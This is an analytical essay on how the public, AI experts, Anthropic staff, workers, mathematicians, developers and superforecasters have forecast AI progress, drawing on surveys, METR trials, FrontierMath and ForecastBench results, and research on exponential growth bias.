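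If Anthropic's staff are right about what current systems can do, the public is roughly right too. But eight broad tasks are a coarse test. People who agree that AI can write a good email and can't yet win a Nobel prize may still disagree about everything in between, where most of the recent progress has happened.

### Expectations in 2017 and in 2026

Meikle predicted that laypeople would also expect slower progress than AI experts did. To test this, he paid 388 Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small tasks, 25 cents each to answer one of two questions that experts had already answered. One was about high-level machine intelligence, meaning a system able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The other was about a computer passing a one-hour Turing test, in which someone exchanges typed messages with it and can't tell it from a person.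 Participants gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the event happening.

| Chance | Machine intelligence: laypeople | Machine intelligence: experts | Turing test: laypeople | Turing test: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2021 | 2022 | 2020 | 2020 |
| 50% | 2040 | 2045 | 2030 | 2040 |
| 90% | 2055 | 2075 | 2050 | 2075 |

The laypeople's median dates were mostly earlier than the experts' and never later. Meikle had only the experts' published medians and so ran no significance tests. The smaller differences may be noise, but none of the results support the prediction.

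By 2026 the public expected slower AI progress than experts did, at least on software. In the spring LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. The median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The three groups nearly agreed about the end of 2026, when they expected AI to reach that success rate on tasks that take a skilled person 3 to 3.5 hours.

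The public's two answers together imply an abrupt slowdown. Going from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3 hours in December is one doubling in about eight months. Going from 3 hours to 8 is another 1.4 doublings, and the public's median allowed about ten years for it, or seven years per doubling. The experts' medians imply about three years per doubling after 2026, and the superforecasters' a little over one year. Medians of separate questions may not describe any one person's view, but all three groups seem to have expected progress to slow, the public by far the most.

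It probably hasn't happened yet. If the 80% horizon had kept doubling every 131 days from the level METR measured in May, it would have reached eight hours in early November 2026. The 27-hour figure METR reported that month is a 50% horizon on harder tasks, but it makes 2037 look very late.

In LEAP's first three surveys, in 2025, the public's median forecast also showed less progress than the experts' in 71% of cases and more in 21%, and was statistically indistinguishable from theirs in 9%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, most of the public participants were especially engaged people who had taken part in earlier research. Only 6% of the public participants foresaw a near-perfect score on FrontierMath by the end of 2030, so an even larger share of the public than of the experts was wrong.

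The forecasts of individual experts and members of the public overlapped a great deal. An expert paired at random with a member of the public expected faster progress about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The public expected driverless cars to make 12% of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, which was more than the 8% superforecasters expected but less than the 20% experts expected.

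Members of the public surveyed by LEAP hardly changed their view of AI's importance between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. Their average rating of its impact for 2040 rose from 7.18 to 7.25 on a ten-point scale. Over roughly the same period, the longest tasks that METR found an AI could complete half the time grew from about two hours of human work to about 12. But the experts' average rating rose by only 0.20, so they were barely more responsive than the public.

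People's attitudes to AI are a poor guide to how fast they expect it to progress. Pew Research Center (2025) found that AI experts were far more positive than the public about AI's potential, including its effect on jobs. In LEAP's 2026 survey, 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years. But a pessimist in these surveys could expect very fast progress. In Anthropic's 2025 survey, 64% of Americans worried about AI taking jobs, a fear that makes little sense for someone who expects the technology to stall soon.

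### Why the two comparisons disagree

The laypeople in Meikle's study expected AI no later than experts did, while members of the public in LEAP expect it later than experts do. The two comparisons differ in at least four ways, any of which could contribute to the conflicting results.

One difference is timing. The Turing-test experts answered in 2009 and the other experts a few years later, whereas Meikle's participants answered after machines had won at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, Go and poker. Even so, experts asked in 2017 might not have given earlier dates. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a median date of 2061 for machines that outperform people at every task. That is a harder standard than most professions, but the result doesn't suggest that experts had become more optimistic than laypeople by then. Experts' dates moved much earlier only after ChatGPT came out.

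The experts were also unusual. All 21 people who gave the Turing-test dates had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence. The question on machine intelligence went to 550 people, including attendees of that conference and of one on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 170 replied. People who attend a conference on building human-level AI presumably expect it sooner than most researchers do. If so, a broader group of experts would have given later dates, and Meikle's laypeople would have looked even more optimistic by comparison. LEAP's panel is much broader.

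The lay samples differed less. Mechanical Turk workers were 36 on average and all online, while LEAP weighted its public to match the US population but drew it largely from keen survey-takers. Both groups may know more about AI than the average adult, in which case the average adult could expect even slower progress.

The type of question probably matters most. People can name a year for human-level AI based only on films they have seen, and almost all the laypeople's medians were round numbers such as 2030, 2040 and 2050. An 80% success rate on eight-hour software tasks is unfamiliar to most people, and LEAP's respondents had a current figure of 1.5 hours to work from. Even the same person would make a different kind of guess when picturing AI from a film than when working upwards from 1.5 hours. A survey that asked the public and experts both questions in the same month could separate this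 effect from the others.

### Anthropic's staff and everyone else

Sacher and colleagues found the widest gap in expectations when they asked about 2030. Of the Anthropic staff who answered, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by then, compared with 39% of US adults.

According to Park's Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the polling company Morning Consult questioned 10,980 adults in August 2026 from a panel that people join by choice, asking half about 2027 and half about 2030. Depending on the question, 12% to 21% said they didn't know, and the reported percentages exclude them. If that range applied to the Nobel question, the 39% would be 31% to 34% of everyone asked. The 1,334 staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option.

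Anthropic's staff know more about AI than most people, but their answers can't be assumed correct. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to apply for a job there, and they gain if it does. Still, AI's results on the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, both after the August survey, support the staff's answers. Mathematics has no Nobel prize, but these discoveries are of comparable rank, and most of the adults with an opinion hadn't expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. It is not yet clear whether AI will make similar discoveries in physics or medicine.

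When Morning Consult repeated the questions with 7,613 adults in the second half of September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen from 39% to 44%, the largest change on any question. That rise is probably too large to be sampling error. The news about Navier–Stokes may have contributed, if enough people had heard it before they were surveyed.

The two groups also differ over how useful AI is. Among US adults who use it at work, 26% say that a task takes at most a quarter of the usual time with AI's help, compared with 59% of Anthropic staff. More than half of the staff think that by 2030 AI could do at least four-fifths of their current work, but 5% of US workers think so about their own jobs.

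Yet the groups seem to reason alike about the consequences. In both, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and the link is about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues used an economic model to estimate the growth in US output for 2030 implied by each person's answers. The median was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff, and beliefs about time savings contributed more to the difference than anything else. Even the public's median would be about twice the usual US growth rate.

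### Whether experience explains the gap

The study's explanation is that most people judge AI from the tools they last tried, which are often free or out of date, while the staff of an AI company see each new model as soon as it works.

Most people have limited contact with AI. In a 2025 YouGov survey cited by Brookings, 56% of US adults used AI tools and 28% used them every week. Anthropic's 2025 survey found that only about 6% of Americans used AI daily both at work and at home. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes workplace use as "widespread but shallow", since in most occupations and tasks fewer than half of workers use AI. In Britain, according to Enock and Margetts, 64% of people who use chatbots at least weekly very often use them for practical tasks such as generating text or looking up facts. These tasks give little idea of what an AI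 agent can do alone over several hours.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

These figures record how much people use AI but not which model they use, so the claim that the public relies on old or free tools remains an assumption. If outdated tools were to blame, the public should also underrate what AI can do today, but the public and the staff largely agreed on what it can do now on the eight tasks.

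A narrower version of the explanation avoids this problem. Trying a tool once shows how good it is, but not how fast it is improving. Someone who has given the same work to each new model for three years has seen the rate of improvement, which a forecast depends on. This would also fit LEAP's results, in which the public nearly agreed with the experts about the coming December but expected AI to do the eight-hour tasks seven years later than the experts did.

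Whether using current models changes people's expectations is harder to establish. In Anthropic's 2025 survey, 54% of people who used AI at work every day worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who never used it. This is a correlation, and it measures worry rather than expectations. The heaviest users were more often young, male, urban and university-educated, and nearly two-thirds described themselves as early adopters of technology, compared with 30% of the public. Anthropic thinks their lower worry probably reflects the outlook of early adopters. People's beliefs about AI may also influence whether they use it, since they were more willing to have AI involved in tasks they already thought it did well.

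The results on jobs are also hard to reconcile. Daily AI users are less worried about jobs than other people, but people who expect AI to do more of their work also expect more unemployment. If using AI raised people's expectations of it, daily users should be more worried. Perhaps regular use makes people more aware of AI's limitations, or perhaps daily users expect higher unemployment but feel safe themselves.

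News of a result can raise forecasts without any hands-on use. For example, AI Digest's FrontierMath forecasts jumped after o3's release. Different people answered before and after the release, but all of them followed AI closely, and it is hard to see what else would explain the jump. The public's five-point rise in a month on the Nobel question also looks more like a response to news than to experience, since few people can have changed how they use AI in that time.

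An experiment could settle how much experience with AI affects people's forecasts by giving a random half of a sample regular access to a current AI agent for a few weeks, then comparing the two halves' forecasts. None of these surveys did that. Anthropic's staff differ from other Americans in occupation, outlook and financial interest as well as experience, so the 52-point gap between them doesn't measure the effect of experience alone.

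## How workers judge AI in their own occupations

Workers know details of their jobs that few AI researchers do, such as which tasks are routine and which only seem routine. This could make them better than outsiders at predicting what AI will do in their occupation. But they may know little about AI, and they may not want to believe it could do their work.

People often expect technology to hurt others more than themselves. Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner (2023), in *Automatability of Occupations, Workers' Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train*, cite a German survey on structural change, the transformation of the economy by digital and other technologies. In it, 53.8% of people thought there were more losers than winners, but only 26.6% counted themselves among the losers. In the researchers' own 2022 survey, 66.2% of workers expected German employees in general to need more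 training, while 50.4% expected people in their own occupation to need it.

In Anthropic's surveys, most Americans worried about AI taking jobs, but very few US workers thought it could do at least four-fifths of their own work by 2030. The two questions differ greatly, though, because a job can be at risk long before AI can do four-fifths of it.

These answers don't show that anyone is wrong. If 27% of Germans are losing from structural change, 20% are gaining and the rest hardly notice it, then the losers outnumber the winners, and most people are right not to count themselves among the losers. To find out whether workers misjudge their own jobs, researchers need a separate estimate for each occupation.

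### A German experiment on automation

Lergetporer and colleagues took such estimates from the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency. Experts mark which of an occupation's core tasks a computer or computer-controlled machine could do without a person. The occupation's score is the share of tasks they mark, so an occupation with three automatable core tasks out of eight scores 37.5%.

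The 3,012 working respondents picked their occupation from a list of more than 4,000 and guessed its score. Of their guesses, 67.5% were too low, 21.4% were too high, and 11.1% were within five percentage points of the score. In occupations scoring below 50%, the median guess was 20% and the median score 25%. In higher-scoring occupations, the median guess was 30% and the median score 75%. Guesses correlated only weakly with scores (0.2), which suggests that workers knew their tasks but not what machines could do with them.

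The experts' scores are also open to doubt. Administrative employees and cleaners of industrial machinery both scored 100%, yet people in the survey were still doing those jobs. The scores reflect the technology of 2019, weight every core task equally however long it takes, and leave out whether automation would be worth the cost. A worker who thought about what an employer might automate would give a lower figure without being wrong about the technology, which may account for part of the 45-point gap.

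The researchers then told a random group of respondents their occupation's score, and asked everyone what share of their own tasks could be automated. In high-scoring occupations, workers who hadn't heard the score said 30.3% on average, and hearing it raised the average by 12.9 percentage points. So even after hearing the expert score, most of them thought their own job was less automatable than their occupation.

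Hearing the score also made workers in these occupations more worried about their professional future, by 16% of a standard deviation, and more willing to train. Without it, they put their chance of taking a training course of at least 120 hours within two years at 37.6%. Hearing it raised that estimate by 4.6 percentage points, which nearly closed the gap with workers in low-scoring occupations, and raised their estimated chance of retraining for a different occupation by 5.2 points.

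The effects appeared only among people under 60 and those without the qualifications for university. Workers who learned their score were no more likely than others to choose a less automatable occupation to retrain for, perhaps because they knew only their own score. The researchers recorded intentions rather than enrolments. The survey took place a few months before ChatGPT came out, so it concerned an older kind of automation.

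### Mathematicians and FrontierMath

Some mathematicians know both their own work and the technology because they help AI companies and research groups test new models. Epoch AI created the FrontierMath problems with more than 60 mathematicians in 2024, and Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, reviewed the problems. According to Live Science's *Mathematicians devised novel problems to challenge advanced AIs' reasoning skills*, Tao thought that solving them "in the near term" would take an expert in the relevant area or someone close to one, such as a graduate student in a related field, perhaps helped by AI and algebra software.

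Yang-Hui He, a mathematician who later wrote problems for FrontierMath, recalls a feeling at its launch that the benchmark would be safe for years and that AI would not get past 5% (He 2026, in *Calabi-Yau at 50*). AI passed 5% within months and could solve nearly all the problems within two years. Hindsight may have exaggerated his memory, but Tao's comment at the time is consistent with it.

In May 2025 Epoch AI flew He and about 30 others to Berkeley to write a harder set of problems, suited to a professional mathematician or a very gifted student. The best score on that set was about 10% in October 2025 and 90% by the following summer.

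Forecasts about research are harder to score. Around the time FrontierMath launched, Epoch AI interviewed Tao, two other Fields medallists (Timothy Gowers and Richard Borcherds) and Evan Chen, an expert on mathematical olympiads. All four thought that AI could in principle automate mathematical research. Borcherds guessed that it would overtake people in about ten years. Tao thought it very unlikely that AI would do research unassisted within three to four years, although he thought a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project might fully automate the field within a decade.

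Borcherds's date is still eight years away, but Tao's forecast already looks too cautious, because he had doubted that AI would work unassisted so soon. In 2026 Epoch AI collected 49 unsolved problems, and by the autumn AI had solved five of them alone and another five together with people. These results fall short of automating most research, and AI has yet to propose a major conjecture that is concrete, hard enough to occupy mathematicians, and free of human steering.

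In March 2025, Daniel Litt, a University of Toronto mathematician known for pushing back against hype, bet that AI would not be able by 2030 to write papers on its own at the level of the best few published in 2025, at a cost similar to that of human experts. He offered three-to-one odds, which makes sense only for someone at least 75% sure of winning. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes Litt as saying he now expects to lose. He also admitted that he had misjudged the models that already existed, despite having tested AI for years.

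Borcherds offered one explanation for such errors. Twenty or thirty years earlier, strong chess players had told him that computers would never understand some things about chess and that progress would soon stop. Players that good could see what the programs of the day were missing. They thought it was essential, but the programs later beat them without it.

Yet expertise in mathematics doesn't seem to have been the main problem, because the AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 also greatly underestimated the pace of progress in mathematics. Few people outside mathematics did better. In 2020 the AI researcher Christian Szegedy predicted that computers would surpass people at proving theorems by 2030, because they had done so at chess in the 1990s and Go in the 2010s. He says mathematicians took this for a joke because it rested on two data points, and he now considers the prediction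 conservative.

Mathematicians were better at forecasting work they already saw AI doing. In the 2024 interviews, Borcherds correctly thought AI was close to being able to formalise much of human mathematics, which means translating it into code that a computer can check line by line. That year, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard began a project to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and expected it to take a team of experts most of a decade. In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude completed a formalisation in 11 days, by a somewhat different route.

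Some have since changed their expectations. Tao later told Live Science that within a few years AI would be able to work through thousands of conjectures.

### Software developers and the time AI saves

Developers use AI more than most workers, so they should be able to judge how it affects their work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested this. METR paid sixteen developers $150 an hour to work on 246 real tasks, mostly bug fixes and new features, in large open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average.

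For each task, the developer first estimated how long it would take with and without AI. The task was then randomly assigned to either allow AI or forbid it. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. The outcome was the ratio of the average time per task with AI allowed to the average time without it, adjusted for each task's estimated difficulty.

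METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, and paid them more the closer they came.

| Whose figure | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Economists, predicting | 39% shorter |
| Machine-learning experts, predicting | 38% shorter |
| Developers, before the tasks | 24% shorter |
| Developers, after the study | 20% shorter |
| Measured | 19% longer |

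The developers expected a task that would take two hours without AI to take about 91 minutes with it. It took them about 143 minutes, and afterwards they believed it had taken about 96.

The time developers predicted for a task correlated quite well with the time it took (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they could tell long tasks from short ones. They were wrong only about the effect of AI. One likely reason is that nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so developers had no direct comparison to learn from. Some also found working with AI less effortful and may have mistaken ease for speed.

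Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent less time writing code and looking things up, but more time writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best, where AI presumably had least to add, yet their experience did not lead them to expect less help.

The outsiders' forecasts were worse than the developers', so knowing the work helped at least a little. But the trial had only 16 developers, and the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict quality standards. Becker and colleagues warned against assuming that AI also slowed people down on smaller or unfamiliar projects.

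A second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so both results are consistent with AI having no effect on task time.

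METR considers both figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did join admitted to holding back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The study therefore lacked the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most. One developer avoided submitting work that AI could do in two hours but would take 20 hours without it.

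Whether the missing tasks hide a large gain depends on whether developers could by then tell where AI helped, which they couldn't in the first trial. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) gives some evidence that they had improved. This reanalysis found that AI cut the time by 6% over the whole sample and by 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. Their predictions were somewhat informative, but a 12% reduction is far smaller than a cut from 20 hours to two.

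### Superforecasters and AI forecasting

Forecasting is an occupation that AI may take over. Since 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute has run ForecastBench, which tests AI models on 500 new yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half come from data series such as inflation rates and sports records, and half from prediction platforms. The Institute compares the models' forecasts with those superforecasters made in July 2024. Because newer models answer different questions from the superforecasters, it adjusts everyone's Brier scores for question difficulty.

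In LEAP's fifth survey, which the Institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat that standard by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Superforecasters had usually expected slower AI progress than experts when the two groups differed, but they expected faster progress in their own work than experts or the public did.

The Institute's summary called superforecasters the most bullish group. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that many of them expected AI to beat the benchmark without expecting it to forecast as well as they do. The superforecasters it quotes said that many of the questions reward access to data more than judgment. They also said that the human answers date from a single exercise in 2024, while new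 AI systems enter every two weeks, so one of them might eventually beat the human score by luck. At least one superforecaster disagreed and thought the last stretch would be "brutally hard for AI".

The company has an obvious interest in the matter, but it seems to be right about what the superforecasters meant. They gave an earlier date than other people did because they knew about forecasting tests, including the weaknesses of this one.

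Even so, 2028 was later than the trend suggested. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported a score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters, where lower is better. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and at that rate they would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* described an AI system whose ForecastBench results were already statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters.

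In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models had likely matched superforecasters. The models have not yet outperformed them, but the date by which superforecasters expected that to happen now looks too late, and the dates given by experts and the public look later still.

Sources disagree about how much the tie matters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* notes that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their answers, though they usually do better in teams. It also cites Metaculus, whose professional forecasters have beaten AI models by a wide margin in every quarterly contest. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* replies that such comparisons leave out systems built for forecasting, which Metaculus itself has found to improve forecasts as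 much as about nine months of progress in the underlying models.

AI models can also score well on the prediction-platform questions by copying the market forecast. The tournament version of ForecastBench includes that forecast in the prompt, and the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with it. Dominus (2026) checked all 527 entrants in August and found that none reliably beat the forecast they were given. The two that came closest were an AI system called Cassi and the superforecasters' median. Because neither reliably beat a forecast that anyone can look up, a tie between them on these questions is weak evidence about their judgment.

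### Today's tools and next year's

The developers in METR's first trial overrated current AI, while Litt and most of the German workers underrated what machines could already do. This is partly because Litt and the developers were judging different things. Litt was judging capability, which can be seen in whether a problem is solved. The developers were judging how much time AI saved them, which also depends on how long it takes to check the AI's work and fit it into a million lines of code.

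A worker could make both errors, overestimating how much time AI saves this month and expecting it to take longer than it will to do the whole task. The closest thing to a test of this in a single group is a METR (2026) survey of 349 engineers, researchers, academics and managers, conducted from February to April 2026, which asked how much AI had increased the speed and value of their work. A researcher might use AI to build a data dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard adds little value if the project hardly needs one. The median respondent said that AI had tripled their speed but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question.

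In answer to identically worded questions, respondents estimated that the value of their work was 1.3 times what it would have been without AI in March 2025 and twice what it would have been in March 2026. They expected it to be 2.5 times as high in March 2027 as it would be without AI.

The figures for 2025 and 2026 may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and people who get a lot out of AI were probably keener to reply. Seven respondents gave figures of ten or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could examine the published work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

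The forecast for 2027, however, implies a slowdown. Repeating the previous year's proportional growth would raise the figure from 2 to about 3.1, and even repeating the absolute gain of 0.7 would raise it to 2.7. The respondents expected less than either, at a time when METR's time horizons were doubling every few months. They may still be right, because longer time horizons don't necessarily make anyone's work more valuable. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would show whether the forecasts that fall short come from those who report the largest gains today.

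## Extending fast growth in a straight line

People who expect too little of AI may be bad at picturing fast growth. When something keeps doubling, each doubling adds more than all the earlier ones put together, but many people expect it to go on adding about the same amount each time. Economists and psychologists call this exponential growth bias. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) describes it as a pervasive tendency to treat exponential functions as straight lines when judging them by intuition.

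The bias has become a popular explanation for forecasts of slow AI progress. The blog post *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* compares these forecasts with press coverage from early 2020, which played down the coronavirus because it had infected only 300 people outside China. People who looked at how quickly cases were doubling correctly expected it to spread worldwide. On this view, AI sceptics make the same mistake as the press when they judge AI's future by what it can't do yet.

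### Experiments with series and savings

Wagenaar and Sagaria published the first experiments in 1975. They asked people to continue a rising series, such as pollution figures. People guessed far too low, whether they saw the figures in a table or a graph.

Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, use a formula to describe how people extend an exponential series. If the true series grows as e^(bx), where x counts the steps, people's guesses grow roughly as αe^(βbx), with α at or slightly above 1 and β usually below 0.2. If a quantity doubles at every step and β is 0.2, the guess grows by about 15% a step. After ten steps, the quantity has grown to 1,024 times its starting value, while the guess has grown to about four times that value.

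The bias also appears in household finances. Stango and Zinman used American surveys from the 1970s and 1980s, in which people estimated the total cost of repaying a $1,000 purchase in 12 monthly instalments and then the interest rate this implied. A total of $1,200 implies an annual rate of about 35%, because the borrower repays part of the loan every month and so owes much less than $1,000 for most of the year. People who overlook this may answer 20%. Households with a larger bias borrowed more and saved less than otherwise similar households, though the survey data can't show that the bias caused the borrowing.

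Meikle tested how the bias changes with the speed of growth and the length of the forecast. He paid 455 Mechanical Turk workers 20 cents each to imagine a bank that takes a $1 deposit and pays a fixed annual return. Each participant saw one of six rates of return and the balance for the first three years, then guessed the balance after 20 and 40 years. Meikle asked them not to use a calculator or scratch paper.

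| Yearly growth | Correct balance, 20 years | Guessed too low | Correct balance, 40 years | Guessed too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6.73 | 61.0% | $45.26 | 79.2% |
| 25% | $87 | 79.5% | $7,523 | 87.7% |
| 50% | $3,325 | 97.6% | $11.1 million | 100% |
| 100% | $1.05 million | 92.3% | $1.1 trillion | 94.9% |
| 250% | $76 billion | 98.6% | $5.8 sextillion | 98.6% |
| 500% | $3.7 quadrillion | 98.6% | $13.4 nonillion | 94.5% |

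At 10% growth over 20 years, the share of participants who guessed too low was not quite significantly different from half. At 50% and above, almost everyone guessed too low, usually by a very large margin. At 50%, the median error implies a typical guess of about $40 after 20 years and $135 after 40.

Meikle concluded that people become less accurate as growth speeds up and the forecast gets longer. He measured accuracy by the dollar gap between the guess and the correct balance, which would widen even if people were always wrong by the same percentage. The share of people who guessed too low is better evidence, and it supports his conclusion for growth rates up to 50%. Above that rate, nearly everyone guessed too low, so the share could hardly rise.

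The rates in the lower half of the table would be implausibly high for bank interest, but some measures of AI grow that fast. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows by about 230% a year.

In 2024 Meikle and Bryan Bonner published some of this research as an article, and Meikle explained the bias to the press by asking whether people would rather have a billion dollars or a penny doubled 64 times. *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds* (University of Kansas, 2024) gives the penny's value as more than $184 billion. The correct figure is about $184 quadrillion, a million times as much, and the penny would be worth roughly $184 billion after only 44 doublings. The penny is the better choice either way, which may be why the error was published.

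### A wrong shape or a wrong rate

A forecaster can underestimate exponential growth by expecting steady additions instead of doublings, or by expecting doublings but overestimating how long each one takes. METR's time horizons show how much each error matters. The best model's 50% horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and Kinniment and colleagues reported a horizon of up to 27 hours in November 2026.

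| Forecast from one hour in March 2025 | Time horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Add an hour every seven months | 3.9 hours |
| Double every seven months | 7.2 hours |
| Double every 131 days | 25 hours |
| METR's highest measurement | 27 hours |

The straight-line forecast is too low by a factor of seven. An exponential curve with the seven-month doubling time that METR had measured since 2019 closes only about a third of that gap, counted in doublings. The rest of the gap is there because growth was faster than that. The 27-hour figure is uncertain, but the seven-month forecast would be too low even if the true figure were 12 hours.

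The 131-day rate gives almost the right answer, but no one could have used it in March 2025, because METR published it in January 2026. Kwa and colleagues had noted in their original paper that growth might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, but they had only six data points. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that the doubling time had fallen from about 210 days historically to 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. Someone who extended the 185-day rate from March 2025 would have forecast about ten hours for November 2026.

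The choice between linear and exponential growth matters more in longer forecasts. Starting from one hour, the straight line and the seven-month doubling both reach two hours after seven months. After five years, the line reaches less than ten hours and the curve about 380. An error in the growth rate also compounds, but a forecaster can limit it by starting again from each new measurement. Cotra did this in January 2026, starting from the five hours of Claude Opus 4.5. Time horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised this to 24 because growth might have become faster. The forecast turned out roughly right because its starting point already included the fast growth of 2025.

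Psychologists disagree about which of the two errors people make in the laboratory. In Wagenaar's formula, people's guesses grow exponentially, but at too low a rate. Jones (1984), in *Perception of inflation*, argued that a polynomial describes the guesses better. A polynomial is a curve such as x² that gets steeper but doesn't keep doubling at regular intervals.

Meikle's results allow a rough check, because the same people guessed for both 20 and 40 years. At 50% growth, someone who thought $1 would become $40 in 20 years would expect $1,600 after 40 if they applied a constant rate, or $79 if they extended a straight line. The typical answer for 40 years was about $135, much closer to the line. The results at 25% growth show the same pattern, so Jones's account fits these guesses better, at least when people guess without calculating.

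### How forecasters explain their own errors

AI forecasters who reviewed their mistakes describe errors of both kinds. Todd found one of each in his forecasts from early 2025, when no one could tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Many of his forecasts were about halfway between the earlier pace and the faster one, but progress continued at the faster pace. He also thinks he gave too little weight to the chance that it would speed up again.

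Todd's other mistake was not fully appreciating that a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who counts percentage points would expect the same improvement to raise a score of 10% only to 12%. Todd's rule works only near the bottom of the S-curve that benchmark scores tend to follow. On a logistic curve, the gain in ability that raises a score from 2% to 4% would raise a score of 50% to 67%, and a score of 90% to about 95%. By the end of 2025 Todd had corrected both mistakes, and he says his forecasts were more accurate after that.

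Respondents to AI Digest's survey mostly got the shape of the growth right when they forecast the revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but their median forecast was about half the outcome. Roughly half of the shortfall came from an outdated starting figure, and the rest came from underestimating growth. The starting figure was $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, while the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. According to Epoch AI, many of those who gave reasons multiplied current revenue by two or three for the coming year, but revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

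Their worst benchmark forecast, 20 points too low, was for Cybench, the set of hacking tasks. Epoch AI concluded from the few dozen written explanations that some respondents hadn't extended the existing trend and had instead pointed to how hard the tasks seemed. Others expected AI companies to keep quiet about high scores, because a model that is good at hacking would attract scrutiny.

Neither explanation involves extending growth in a straight line. Someone who judges a test by its difficulty isn't considering how quickly scores are rising. The guess about secrecy concerned what companies would publish, not what their models could do, so a respondent could have expected very fast progress and still given a low forecast.

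The respondents who gave reasons for their answers on weapons also focused on difficulty. A model could reach OpenAI's "high" grade for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks by helping an expert develop a novel threat or by giving meaningful help to people with basic training. Many respondents argued that truly novel threats would be hard for a model to develop, and they seem to have been right. But they also didn't expect models to help beginners much, and such help was enough to raise the grade.

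Other forecasts were too high. A few people forecast average scores on RE-Bench above the maximum of about 1.82, apparently because they extended the growth without checking for a ceiling. The SWE-bench Verified forecasts that relied on the steep part of the S-curve were also too high. People who understand the shape of the curve can still misjudge how far progress will move along it in the next year.

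### Reasons for caution

A slow forecast may also reflect a deliberate judgement that growth will soon slow. Exponential growth in the real world always stops eventually. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* calculates that a quantity doubling twice a year grows about a million-fold in a decade. If a one-hour time horizon grew that much, AI could complete tasks that take a person about 500 years of full-time work. That may happen, but a forecaster can doubt it without misunderstanding exponential growth. The post acknowledges that progress could level off, and that the case for continued growth is weaker for AI than it was for the coronavirus.

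Forecasters had also recently seen predictions that were too bold. The annual State of AI Report makes about ten predictions for the following year and grades them in the next edition. Of the 69 made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed. Many of the failures were presumably events that didn't happen within the twelve months allowed. People who choose bold predictions to make a report interesting should expect to miss more often than people who give their median forecasts.

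In early 2025, Greenblatt saw reasonably strong arguments that progress that year would be very fast, with 50% time horizons reaching eight hours by August. By August, the best horizon METR had measured was a little over two hours. Greenblatt concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than in the past, but without any very large jumps. Six months later, METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Anyone who had lowered their expectations a lot after the summer of 2025 would soon have been surprised.

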